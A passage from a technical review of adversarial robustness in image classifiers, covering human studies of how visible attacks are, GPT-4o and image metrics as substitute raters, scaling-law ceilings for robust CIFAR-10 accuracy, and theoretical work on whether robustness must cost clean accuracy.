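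The 346 participants had passed a test for colour blindness and a comprehension check, in which they had to find the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 genuine and 50 altered photographs, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further items were attention checks. Each participant saw altered photographs from only one attack, and each attack had 50 to 74 participants.

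| Attack | Success | Mean rating of altered images | Mean rating of genuine images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if an equivalence test placed the gap within ±0.2 points. All six attacks failed, and the smallest gap was more than five times the margin. The team derived the margin from the first three experiments by drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants and observing how much the mean rating of genuine photographs varied. Choosing a margin from the same data would be a weakness if the results were close, but none of these attacks would have counted as imperceptible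 under any sensible margin.

Natural Color Fool fools the robust network almost every time, often by giving the whole picture a strong, unrealistic tint. cAdv leaves distinct patches of colour, while SemanticAdv tends towards a subtler grey. DiffAttack mostly alters edges in the background but can make textures unnaturally smooth or garble written text. ACA effectively produces a new picture that only vaguely resembles the original. The participants rated authenticity and did not name the objects, so the study does not establish that all of these images still show their original class.

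AdvPP is the hardest attack to spot. It sharpens edges slightly and deforms parts of the background. It also made participants doubt the genuine photographs, which scored an average of only 0.59. Participants took about 8 seconds per image, compared with 6 to 7 in the recolouring and DiffAttack experiments. But AdvPP fooled the network on only 241 photographs.

The participants knew they were looking for edited pictures and had just seen examples, and every other picture they saw was altered. Someone looking at a photograph for another reason would probably notice less. But the changes would have been easier to find if the participants had seen the original beside the altered version.

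### Whether success comes at the price of visibility

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success does not correlate with how imperceptible it is, but their figures suggest that more successful attacks are more visible. One can measure this relationship by ranking the six attacks by success and by visibility, treating the attack with the lowest mean rating as the most visible.

| Attack | Rank by success | Rank by visibility | Difference squared |
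|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DiffAttack | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| ACA | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| cAdv | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| SemanticAdv | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| AdvPP | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, and Spearman's formula for the rank correlation gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{6\,(6^2-1)} \approx 0.83 .$$

A value of 1 would mean the two rankings are identical. With only six attacks, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.06 (exact two-sided test), slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The correlation falls to 0.71 if visibility is measured by the gap between genuine and altered images. The data therefore suggest a trade-off but do not establish one.

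A seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA (Fangcheng Liu and co-workers, 2023), fits the pattern. It builds its images using a group of other networks and stops at the smallest change that seems to work. It fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 3.6% of the photographs. Its mean rating was −0.52, practically the same as AdvPP's, and it also failed the equivalence test. Adding it raises the correlation to 0.89, which would pass the 5% threshold. But this attack had no access to the target, an obvious cause of its low success that is unrelated to visibility.

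Each attack also ran at only one setting. Fazlija and colleagues used the default settings or those recommended by the attacks' inventors, most of which came from work on standard networks. A stronger setting of AdvPP would presumably fool the robust network more often but look worse, and a weaker setting of Natural Color Fool might look better but fail more often. One result for each of the six attacks cannot show how its success rate changes with the appearance of its images. A fair ranking would need several settings per attack, as in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues.

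The choice of photographs probably made the attacks harder. The network was most confident about these images, so fooling it should take larger changes than it would on average images. Across ImageNet as a whole, attacks may therefore succeed more often and with less visible changes.

It is also unclear how much of the visibility is due to adversarial training. Fazlija and colleagues note that the recolourings look cruder than the examples in the original papers. They suggest that attacking a robust model may have required larger changes, or that the attacks' inventors may have picked flattering examples. Testing these explanations would require running the same attacks directly on a standard ResNet-50 and showing people those images too. The study did neither. It also did not include an ordinary norm-bounded attack, so it has no ratings for perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255 to compare on the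 same scale.

The team also tested the finished images on four standard networks. ACA's images transferred best and cut the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 98.9% to 26.6%. Natural Color Fool's images left it at 65.6%, although all of them had fooled the robust version. Within each attack, the number of networks an image fooled had little relation to how good it looked to people, with rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08. These correlations compare images from the same attack, so they don't contradict a trade-off between attacks.

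### Can a program replace the viewers?

A study of one attack with 50 participants costs about £215, so Fazlija and colleagues tested cheaper alternatives. They gave GPT-4o, a vision-language model released by OpenAI in 2024, much the same instructions as the participants and asked it to rate each image separately. This would cost less than $5 per attack. They also computed 15 image-quality measures that compare an altered image with its original, including LPIPS and SSIM, and correlated each measure with the average human rating of each image.

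| Attack | People's mean rating | GPT-4o's mean rating | Altered images that GPT-4o rated as modified | Best of the 15 measures and its rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% | PSNR, 0.15 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% | PieAPP, 0.17 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% | TOPIQ, 0.27 |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% | TOPIQ, 0.14 |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% | TOPIQ, 0.46 |
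| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% | TOPIQ, 0.10 |

GPT-4o ranks the six attacks in roughly the same order as people do, with a rank correlation of about 0.77. It also rated 95.8% of the genuine photographs as real. But it gave AdvPP's images a positive average score, meaning it judged them more genuine than not, while people leaned towards judging them fake. GPT-4o can catch crude attacks cheaply, but a good score from it is weak evidence that an attack would fool people, and its errors are largest for the attacks that are hardest to see.

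The 15 measures did worse, and none was reliable across all six attacks. TOPIQ, which compares the two pictures using a neural network's features, was the best measure for four attacks, but its highest correlation was 0.46, for SemanticAdv, and its correlation for cAdv was slightly negative.

These correlations are weaker than the 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues found for LPIPS, but the two studies measured different things. Laidlaw and colleagues averaged over groups of images with small, medium and large changes, which are much easier to rank than single images from one attack at one setting. Their participants also compared each image with its original, as LPIPS does. People who judge an image alone don't know how much it was changed, and a large change can look natural while a small one looks wrong.

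Measures that compare whole sets of images gave the most misleading results. The Fréchet distance, a standard score for image generators, compares the overall statistics of features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images. By this measure, Natural Color Fool was by far the closest to genuine photographs, at 147, and AdvPP was the furthest away, at 1,865, which is the reverse of what people saw. Set size may partly explain this, because estimates of the distance run high when there are few images. Natural Color Fool supplied about 2,700 images and AdvPP 241, so an attack could score better simply because it succeeded more often.

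## When an attack on a robust model changes what people see

Adversarial training may change what a successful attack looks like. The argument has three steps:

1. A robust model relies more than a standard model on features that people also use, such as the shape of an animal's head.
2. To fool it, an attack therefore has to alter those features.
3. If it alters them enough, people will see a different object too.

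If all three steps hold, some of the errors counted against robust models are not clearly errors. Suppose an attack makes a photograph of a horse look like a dog to both people and the network. "Dog" is then a reasonable answer. Because the attack does not preserve the label, the picture is an invalid adversarial image and not an example of an imperceptible attack.

The first step follows from adversarial training, which teaches a network to rely on features that an attacker cannot reverse within the bound. Suppose a faint texture differs by 2 units between cats and dogs, the shape of the head differs by 20, and the bound lets an attacker shift either by 3. The texture helps with clean pictures, but the training attack can always reverse it, so the network learns to ignore it and rely on the head. The weak point of this step is that people may not use the same features as the network.

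### Attacks computed on standard models

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, looked for effects on people by attacking standard networks rather than robust ones. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool one it wasn't designed for. They put a filter in front of each network to imitate the human eye, which sees less sharply away from the centre of its gaze. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 steps of 255, enough for people to notice on the screen.

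The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Noise alone could explain that, so the team also added each perturbation upside down, which keeps its strength and texture but breaks its match with the picture. Each participant worked on one or more of three pairs of classes, which gave 91 comparisons. In 61 of them, accuracy was lower with the perturbation the right way up than upside down.

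In another test, neither of the two answers offered was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. For all three pairs of classes, they chose the class the attack favoured more often than chance. But people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original class. Perturbations computed on standard networks therefore contain something that human vision responds to, but in this experiment it only influenced hurried guesses.

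*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports an effect on people, but an influence on perception is weaker than a change of label. Someone who finds a perturbed image of an elephant very slightly more like a clock will still call it an elephant.

Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks respond to adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people can anticipate which label a machine will give an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak and varied widely between participants and images. They attribute much of it to educated guesses based on colour and the few answers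 available. When they controlled for such factors, agreement dropped to near chance. Even if Zhou and Firestone are right, people who can guess a machine's label don't necessarily see the object themselves.

### The same photographs attacked through robust models

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered the same photographs using attacks computed on one standard ResNet-50 and three robust ones, trained under ℓ2 bounds of 1, 3 and 10. They showed the altered photographs to 119 people. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the viewer chose from nine familiar categories, including dog, bird and crab.

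When the team computed perturbations of length 30 on the robust network trained at a bound of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Perturbations of the same length computed on the standard network had almost no effect. When the attack on the robust network aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Mixing in part of a real picture of the target category, up to the same length, made no difference to their answers. The effect of the robust network's perturbations was much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on a brief look, unlike the effect that Elsayed and colleagues found.

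This is strong evidence for the third step and good evidence for the first. Changes that affect a robust network's output can also change what people see, while changes of equal size that affect a standard network's output do not.

But the perturbations were large by the standards of adversarial training. A length of 30 is ten times the bound this network was trained for. Spread evenly over a 224×224 photograph, it changes every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. The usual ImageNet bound of 4/255 allows a length of 6.09 at most, and fewer than 10% of answers moved to the chosen category until the length reached about 9. The experiment therefore does not show that attacks within 4/255 change anyone's answer. Gaziv and colleagues call the changes small because two ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart and random noise of length 30 does not stop people from recognising the object.

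Two other results suggest that people and robust networks match less closely. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to make people err as often as a second network of the same kind. Perturbations made with networks trained under an ℓ∞ bound, as most models on the public leaderboard are, were also significantly worse at steering people's perception than those made with networks trained under an ℓ2 bound.

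### Where robust models and people disagree

People and robust models can share features and still place the boundary between two categories differently. Reznik and colleagues exposed such differences with generated pictures, each designed to make two robust ImageNet models disagree. Because of that design, the four models used to make the pictures had to agree with people about half the time on average.

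The design could have shown one model beating the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose answers followed one model's preferences, that model agreed with them on 85.5% to 87.9% of its pictures. No model came close to that level with real participants. Even on pictures where all ten viewers gave the same answer, agreement stayed between 45.3% and 54.5%, so unclear pictures do not explain the result.

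The stronger evidence comes from the 17 other robust models, which agreed with participants 14 percentage points less often than participants agreed with one another. The models agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, and would have done so far more often if adversarial training had given them all the human boundary. The more robust of the 17 showed no sign of agreeing better with people.

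These pictures are far from ordinary photographs, so adversarial training gives a network no guidance on them. The comparison also includes no standard models, so it cannot show whether adversarial training made the networks' responses more or less like people's. According to Reznik and colleagues, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) compared standard and robust models on digits and small colour pictures, and people tended to agree with the robust model when the two disagreed.

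The first step therefore holds as a comparison with standard models. But robust models still classify images partly in ways that people don't, which undermines the second step, since an attacker may be able to exploit these differences and leave the features that people use largely intact. Measuring how often that happens within the usual bound requires experiments on the attacked images.

### A predicted ceiling for CIFAR-10

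Bartoldson and colleagues began with a different question. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled at about 71%, and they wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 to 100 million generated images, using generators of different quality. They then fitted a formula to the test loss, which mixes the loss on clean and attacked images:

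$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\kappa}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $F$ is the Fréchet distance between generated and real images, which is zero when their statistics match. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grow, but the third remains however large both become. The fitted values are $A = 6.69$, $B = 9.89$, $E = 0.48$, $\alpha = 0.24$, $\beta = 0.23$, $\zeta = -0.28$ and $\kappa = 0.16$. Because $\kappa$ is positive, lower-quality generated images raise the third term.

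A straight line fitted to the same experiments converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

The team's best network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, with $F$ at about 1.65. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the first row below. The other rows remove the limits on size and then on image quality.

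| Case | Loss from network size | Loss from amount of data | Remaining loss | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 74% |
| Unlimited size and data, same image quality | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 84% |
| Unlimited size and data, perfect images | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

The real network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, which usually gives results about one percentage point lower than this PGD attack, so the formula describes the network well. Most of the network's loss comes from the formula's third term. More computation with the same generators would therefore stop improving robust accuracy at about 84%, and the predicted ceiling near 90% assumes flawless generated images.

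Progress towards that ceiling is slow because the exponents are small. Doubling the size of the network reduces the first term by only 15%. Cutting the first two terms to a tenth would require a network about 15,000 times as large and about 22,000 times as many images. Computation grows with the product of the two, so it would rise from the best network's 10²¹ operations to several times 10²⁹. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That many operations would take 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024 about 3,000 years.

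The formula made useful predictions within the range of the experiments. According to the formula, the previous record network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. The team used the same amount of computation to train a network with less than a third as many parameters on more images, and it beat the old record by about a point.

The ceiling is much less certain, because it is extrapolated over nearly nine orders of magnitude in computation, to an image quality that no generator has reached. A second version of the formula, which fits the poorest images better, puts $E$ at 0.52, which the same conversion turns into a ceiling of 87%. All the networks were WideResNets trained in the same way, and another design could have a different limit. The formula does not cover the transformer of Wu and colleagues, which already scores 1.3 points higher.

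### What people see in the images that fool the best network

A ceiling below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from the images themselves. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three people classified the attacked versions into the ten CIFAR-10 classes, marked their confidence as low or high, and later did the same with the clean versions. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the attacked versions.

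The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. 1,902 images were valid and 727 (28%) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong label. For example, a cat had taken on the features of a bird. In the rest, the raters could no longer make out a clear object.

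If people would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46%. This is close to the formula's ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that attacks within 8/255 make about a tenth of the images unrecognisable as their original class. They propose leaving invalid images out of the benchmark, which raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273).

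The match with the formula may be partly a coincidence, because the attack did not cause all of the human errors. People's accuracy on these images was 25% lower after the attack. Since they classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, they must have classified about 85% of the clean ones correctly if the 25% is a proportion, or 89% if it is a difference in percentage points. So three or four of the roughly ten points of human error would have occurred without the attack. Pictures of 32×32 pixels are sometimes hard to read, and the 2,629 images include about 630 that the network misclassified even without the attack.

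All three raters belonged to the research team. They knew the ten classes well, which should have helped them, but they also knew what the study was about. The team released some of the images as an online quiz so that others could add their answers. The figure of 90.46% also depends on the 7,371 images that nobody rated. If people misread 2% of those, the figure would fall to 89%. People may find it easier to recognise the object in a larger picture attacked within the same bound, so the share of invalid images on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about the share on ImageNet.

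The raters saw no images attacked through a standard network, so this study alone cannot show that robustness made the attacks misleading to people. The comparison by Gaziv and colleagues makes that explanation plausible, but it used larger images and larger changes.

Despite these weaknesses, the study limits how much the argument from features can explain. The network had classified about 2,000 of the 2,629 images correctly before the attack. Even if all 727 invalid images were among these, about 1,270 successful attacks would remain on images that people could still recognise, or nearly 14% of all the images the network first classified correctly. In those cases, the attack either altered features that people do not use or altered the ones they do use too little to change their answer. Invalid images therefore explain only the smaller part of robust models' remaining error.

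Attacks that change what people see may also affect training. In one example from Bartoldson and colleagues, ten steps of PGD, the usual attack in training, made a horse look like something between a horse and a dog. The network must still learn to label such a picture "horse". The team calls this evidence preliminary and did not measure how often this happens.

### When the model should change its answer and does not

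A network that learns to keep its answer on such pictures can end up with the opposite fault. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study images in which a change within the bound gives the picture a new label for people but leaves the model's answer the same. They call these invariance adversarial examples. With $f$ for the model and $g$ for the label that people give, an altered version $x'$ of a correctly classified image $x$ is one if

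$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad g(x') \neq g(x), \qquad \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon,$$

and people still recognise $x'$ as a member of some class.

For any image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a recognisable picture of another class. If the training bound is larger than ε*, a network that never changes its answer within the bound must misclassify some picture. If the bound is smaller, changes just outside it may still fool the network without changing the class people see. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a goldfinch photograph, where a change of ℓ2 length 19 can replace the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is invisible.

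A distance that always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes would solve this problem. But finding one is as hard as the classification task itself, because it would let anyone classify a new picture by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

The team used the handwritten digits of MNIST because networks had become robust to large changes only on that dataset. For each digit, a program found the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used the difference between the two to alter the original within the bound. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program's attacks succeeded on 21% of the images at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. When a member of the team altered 50 digits by hand at 0.4, 88% of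 the attacks succeeded.

One of the tested networks came with a proof that it classifies at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the program made at this bound, the network gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%, about as often as guessing would. The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answer as the original label, even for images that people now label differently.

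Adversarial training made this fault worse. Networks trained with larger bounds agreed with people less often on the altered digits, and even networks trained with bounds below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. Shifting and rotating the digits during training helped somewhat, but networks trained with large bounds still did worse than the undefended one.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute the fault to features that are predictive and very robust but unrelated to how people read digits. Every digit in MNIST is centred and upright, and the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8. An attack at 0.4 cannot hide that number, so adversarial training rewards a network for using it. This is a direct counterexample to the reasoning behind the first step of the argument, because a feature can survive every attack in training even if people don't use it.

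A bound of 0.4 is 102/255, far above the 8/255 usual for CIFAR-10, so these figures do not carry over to photographs. But the invalid images found by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that 8/255 already exceeds ε* for some CIFAR-10 images. On roughly 280 of them, the network and most of the raters gave the same new class, and the benchmark counted the network's answer as an error. To get a perfect score, a network would have to give the old label to all of these images. The benchmark would also count the network as correct if an attack changed what people see and the network kept its old answer. Any such cases would be among the 7,371 images that the raters never saw, and they would inflate both the original score of 73.71% and the revised one of 79.49%.

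## Whether robustness must cost clean accuracy

Robust models nearly always classify unaltered images less accurately than standard models do. In Bunzel's count, only two robust models were more accurate than an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The definitions of robustness and accuracy do not require this trade-off. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) notes that a classifier's robust error is never smaller than its error on clean images, because the attacker may leave an image unchanged. A perfectly robust classifier would therefore also be perfectly accurate. Any conflict must come from the images, the amount of training data, the network or the way it learns.

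### A task in which the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. They invented a task with two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}, \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

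The strong feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each weak feature is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on η for one class and −η for the other. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, which puts its centre three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average therefore matches the label 99.87% of the time.

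An attacker who may change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the expected value of the average from 0.03 to −0.03. The sign of the average is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it.

The theorem covers every possible classifier, including ones that combine both sources. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and the attacker's bound is at least 2η, then

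$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

An example whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features average −0.03 could belong to either class. It may be an unattacked member of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong, as it is for 5% of that class. Or it may be a member of class +1 whose strong feature is correct, as it is for 95% of that class, but an attacker has reversed its weak features. The classifier cannot tell these cases apart, so any answer it gives is wrong for one of them. By favouring the attacked examples, it gains at most 95/5, or 19, points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gives up.

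| Clean accuracy (p = 0.95) | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, as the last row shows. Giving up four points of clean accuracy therefore raises the limit on robust accuracy from 19% to 95%. More training data cannot loosen the limit, because the limit follows from the data distribution rather than from a failure to learn.

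To apply this to photographs, one has to assume that they resemble the invented task in these respects:

- No feature beyond the attacker's reach predicts the label perfectly. If $p$ were 1, the strong feature alone would give perfect accuracy on both counts.
- Standard networks get part of their accuracy from weak features.
- A change within the usual bound can reverse those weak features all at once.

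Tsipras and colleagues found some support for the second assumption in linear classifiers for MNIST digits. A standard classifier put weight on pixels only weakly related to the label, while a robust one did not. Leaving those pixels out made a classifier fairly robust without adversarial training, and putting them back raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. The third assumption is also plausible, since attacks within 8/255 reduce a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero.

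The first assumption is the most doubtful, because people seem to classify photographs well using features that small changes do not affect. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. Their proof does not cover this conjecture about photographs. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise states the theorem only as a claim that such distributions exist.

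### Whether photographs fit the assumptions

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether classes of real images lie too close together for a classifier to be robust. If they did, some images of different classes would be within 2ε of each other in the ℓ∞ norm, and an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε could turn both into the same picture. They measured the smallest distances between images of different classes in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes). The table gives the bounds and distances in units of 1/255 of the pixel range.

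| Dataset | Bound ε | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

All the distances are more than twice the bound. The bound for Restricted ImageNet is unusually small, but the distances would also be well over twice the usual bound of 4 steps. Yang and colleagues had to exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN.

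They then proved that well-separated classes always allow an accurate and robust classifier. It assigns an image to the class with the nearest member:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \; \min_{z \in \mathcal{X}^{(i)}} \|x-z\|_\infty ,$$

where $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of all images in class $i$. An unaltered CIFAR-10 picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 54 steps from every other. After a change of 8 steps, it is at most 8 steps from its own class and at least 46 from the others, so the answer stays the same.

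This proof does not apply to the invented task, whose classes overlap. The task's weak features follow normal distributions, which have no upper or lower limit, so any combination of them can occur in either class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

That conclusion is stronger than the measurements allow. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the invented distribution, with its 10,000 weak features, any two examples of opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is 50 times the attacker's bound of 0.06. The sample would pass the separation test, even though the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on new examples. Large ℓ∞ distances are easy to get in high dimensions because two examples need to differ greatly in only one feature. Two different photographs of the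 same class are usually far apart as well.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite dataset does not establish what is true of the whole distribution. They still expect that a classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on the test sets, which contain no close pairs of images from different classes. Such a classifier exists for any fixed test set, but the one in the proof depends on the class of every image, including the test images.

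They also cite calculations of the lowest robust error any classifier could have, which was zero for typical values of the perturbation bound ε. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) traces this approach to optimal transport, a theory of how best to match two sets of points. If an attacker can turn a cat and a dog into the same picture, every classifier must get one of them wrong, and the calculation adds up these unavoidable errors. A finite dataset whose classes are more than 2ε apart has no such errors, so the zero result follows from the separation and is not independent evidence.

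Even if a classifier that is both robust and accurate exists, training may not find it. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones. On test images, these figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The team attributes this to training methods that generalise poorly. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3%, but its clean accuracy remained nine points below a standard network's. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

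People's labels can also change well within the distance that separates photographs of different classes. Bartoldson and colleagues found CIFAR-10 images that most of their raters assigned to a new class after a change of at most 8 steps, while the closest photographs of different classes are 54 steps apart. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) distinguishes two meanings of robustness: classifying every nearby image correctly, and giving every nearby image the label that is correct for the original. If the correct label changes within the bound, no classifier can do both. This conflict lowers clean accuracy only to the extent that ordinary photographs resemble the altered ones.

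### How many examples robust learning needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which one training example is enough for an accurate classifier but not for a robust one. The two classes have opposite centres, θ and −θ, in $d$ dimensions, and each example is its class centre plus random noise. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, and the noise in each entry can be larger, up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

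A program can learn a classifier from a single labelled example by using the example's values as weights, with the signs reversed if the example belongs to class −θ. Most of each weight is noise, but when the classifier adds up thousands of weighted values from a new example, the noise mostly cancels out and the small contributions of θ accumulate, so the classifier is wrong at most 1% of the time.

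An attacker can stop the noise from cancelling by moving every value by ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε times the total size of the weights, and noise makes the weights large. If the program averages $n$ examples, the noise in the weights shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt n$, and so does most of the attacker's influence. Schmidt and colleagues show that the number of examples needed for robust learning satisfies

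$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c',$$

with constants $c$ and $c'$, for bounds that are neither tiny nor larger than a quarter of the typical entry of θ. Below the lower limit, the robust error of any learning method is close to 50%, as bad as always giving the same answer. A 224×224 photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so in this model it would take about seven times as many examples at the same ε, leaving the logarithm aside.

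The number of examples needed for robustness depends on the distribution of the data as well as its dimension. In a variant of the task, every value is −1 or +1, and random flips replace the noise. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate on clean data. But a classifier that rounds each value to −1 or +1 before adding them up needs no more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy, because a small perturbation cannot push a value across zero. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding layer alone made a network almost as robust as the best ones of the time at ε = 0.1. Rounding does not help in the same way with ordinary colour photographs, because many of their values lie close to any threshold.

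This account explains why robust accuracy is lower than clean accuracy when data are limited, but by itself it does not explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. In the bell-curve task, a program given enough examples finds a single classifier with clean and robust errors of at most 1% each.

### How correct extra examples can raise clean error

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled pictures to the training data. Even correct extra examples can make a model less accurate on clean inputs, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows for linear regression, where the program predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs.

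Suppose the true weights of the first two inputs are 1 and 0, so the second input is irrelevant. The original training data contain no information about either weight. Many weights would fit, and the learning rule picks the smallest, 0 and 0. Now someone adds a correctly labeled example in which both inputs are 1 and the answer is 1. The smallest weights that fit are now 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is closer to its true value, but the program now relies on the irrelevant second input.

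Whether this hurts depends on how much each input varies in ordinary data. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the average squares of the two inputs and they are uncorrelated, the clean error is

$$\lambda_1 (1-\hat\theta_1)^2 + \lambda_2\,\hat\theta_2^{\,2},$$

where $\hat\theta_1$ and $\hat\theta_2$ are the learned weights. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. It rises whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. With enough varied examples the data determine both weights, and the problem disappears.

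Adversarial training forces a network to fit each training image and the images very close to it. Many functions can do this, and training may produce one that is less accurate on other images. This could happen even though a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists in this case, unlike in the task studied by Tsipras and colleagues.

The two groups also report different effects of more training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, mainly on MNIST, and reduced it as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank with more labelled data. They cite a proof by Min and co-workers (2020) that could reconcile these findings. It shows that the loss first grows and then disappears as data accumulate if perturbations are too weak to change the true class, but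 persists even with unlimited data if they are strong enough to change it. The images in which people saw a different class after changes within 8/255 suggest that the usual CIFAR-10 bound is strong enough to change the true class of some pictures.

Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy, robust self-training, uses images without labels:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled images.
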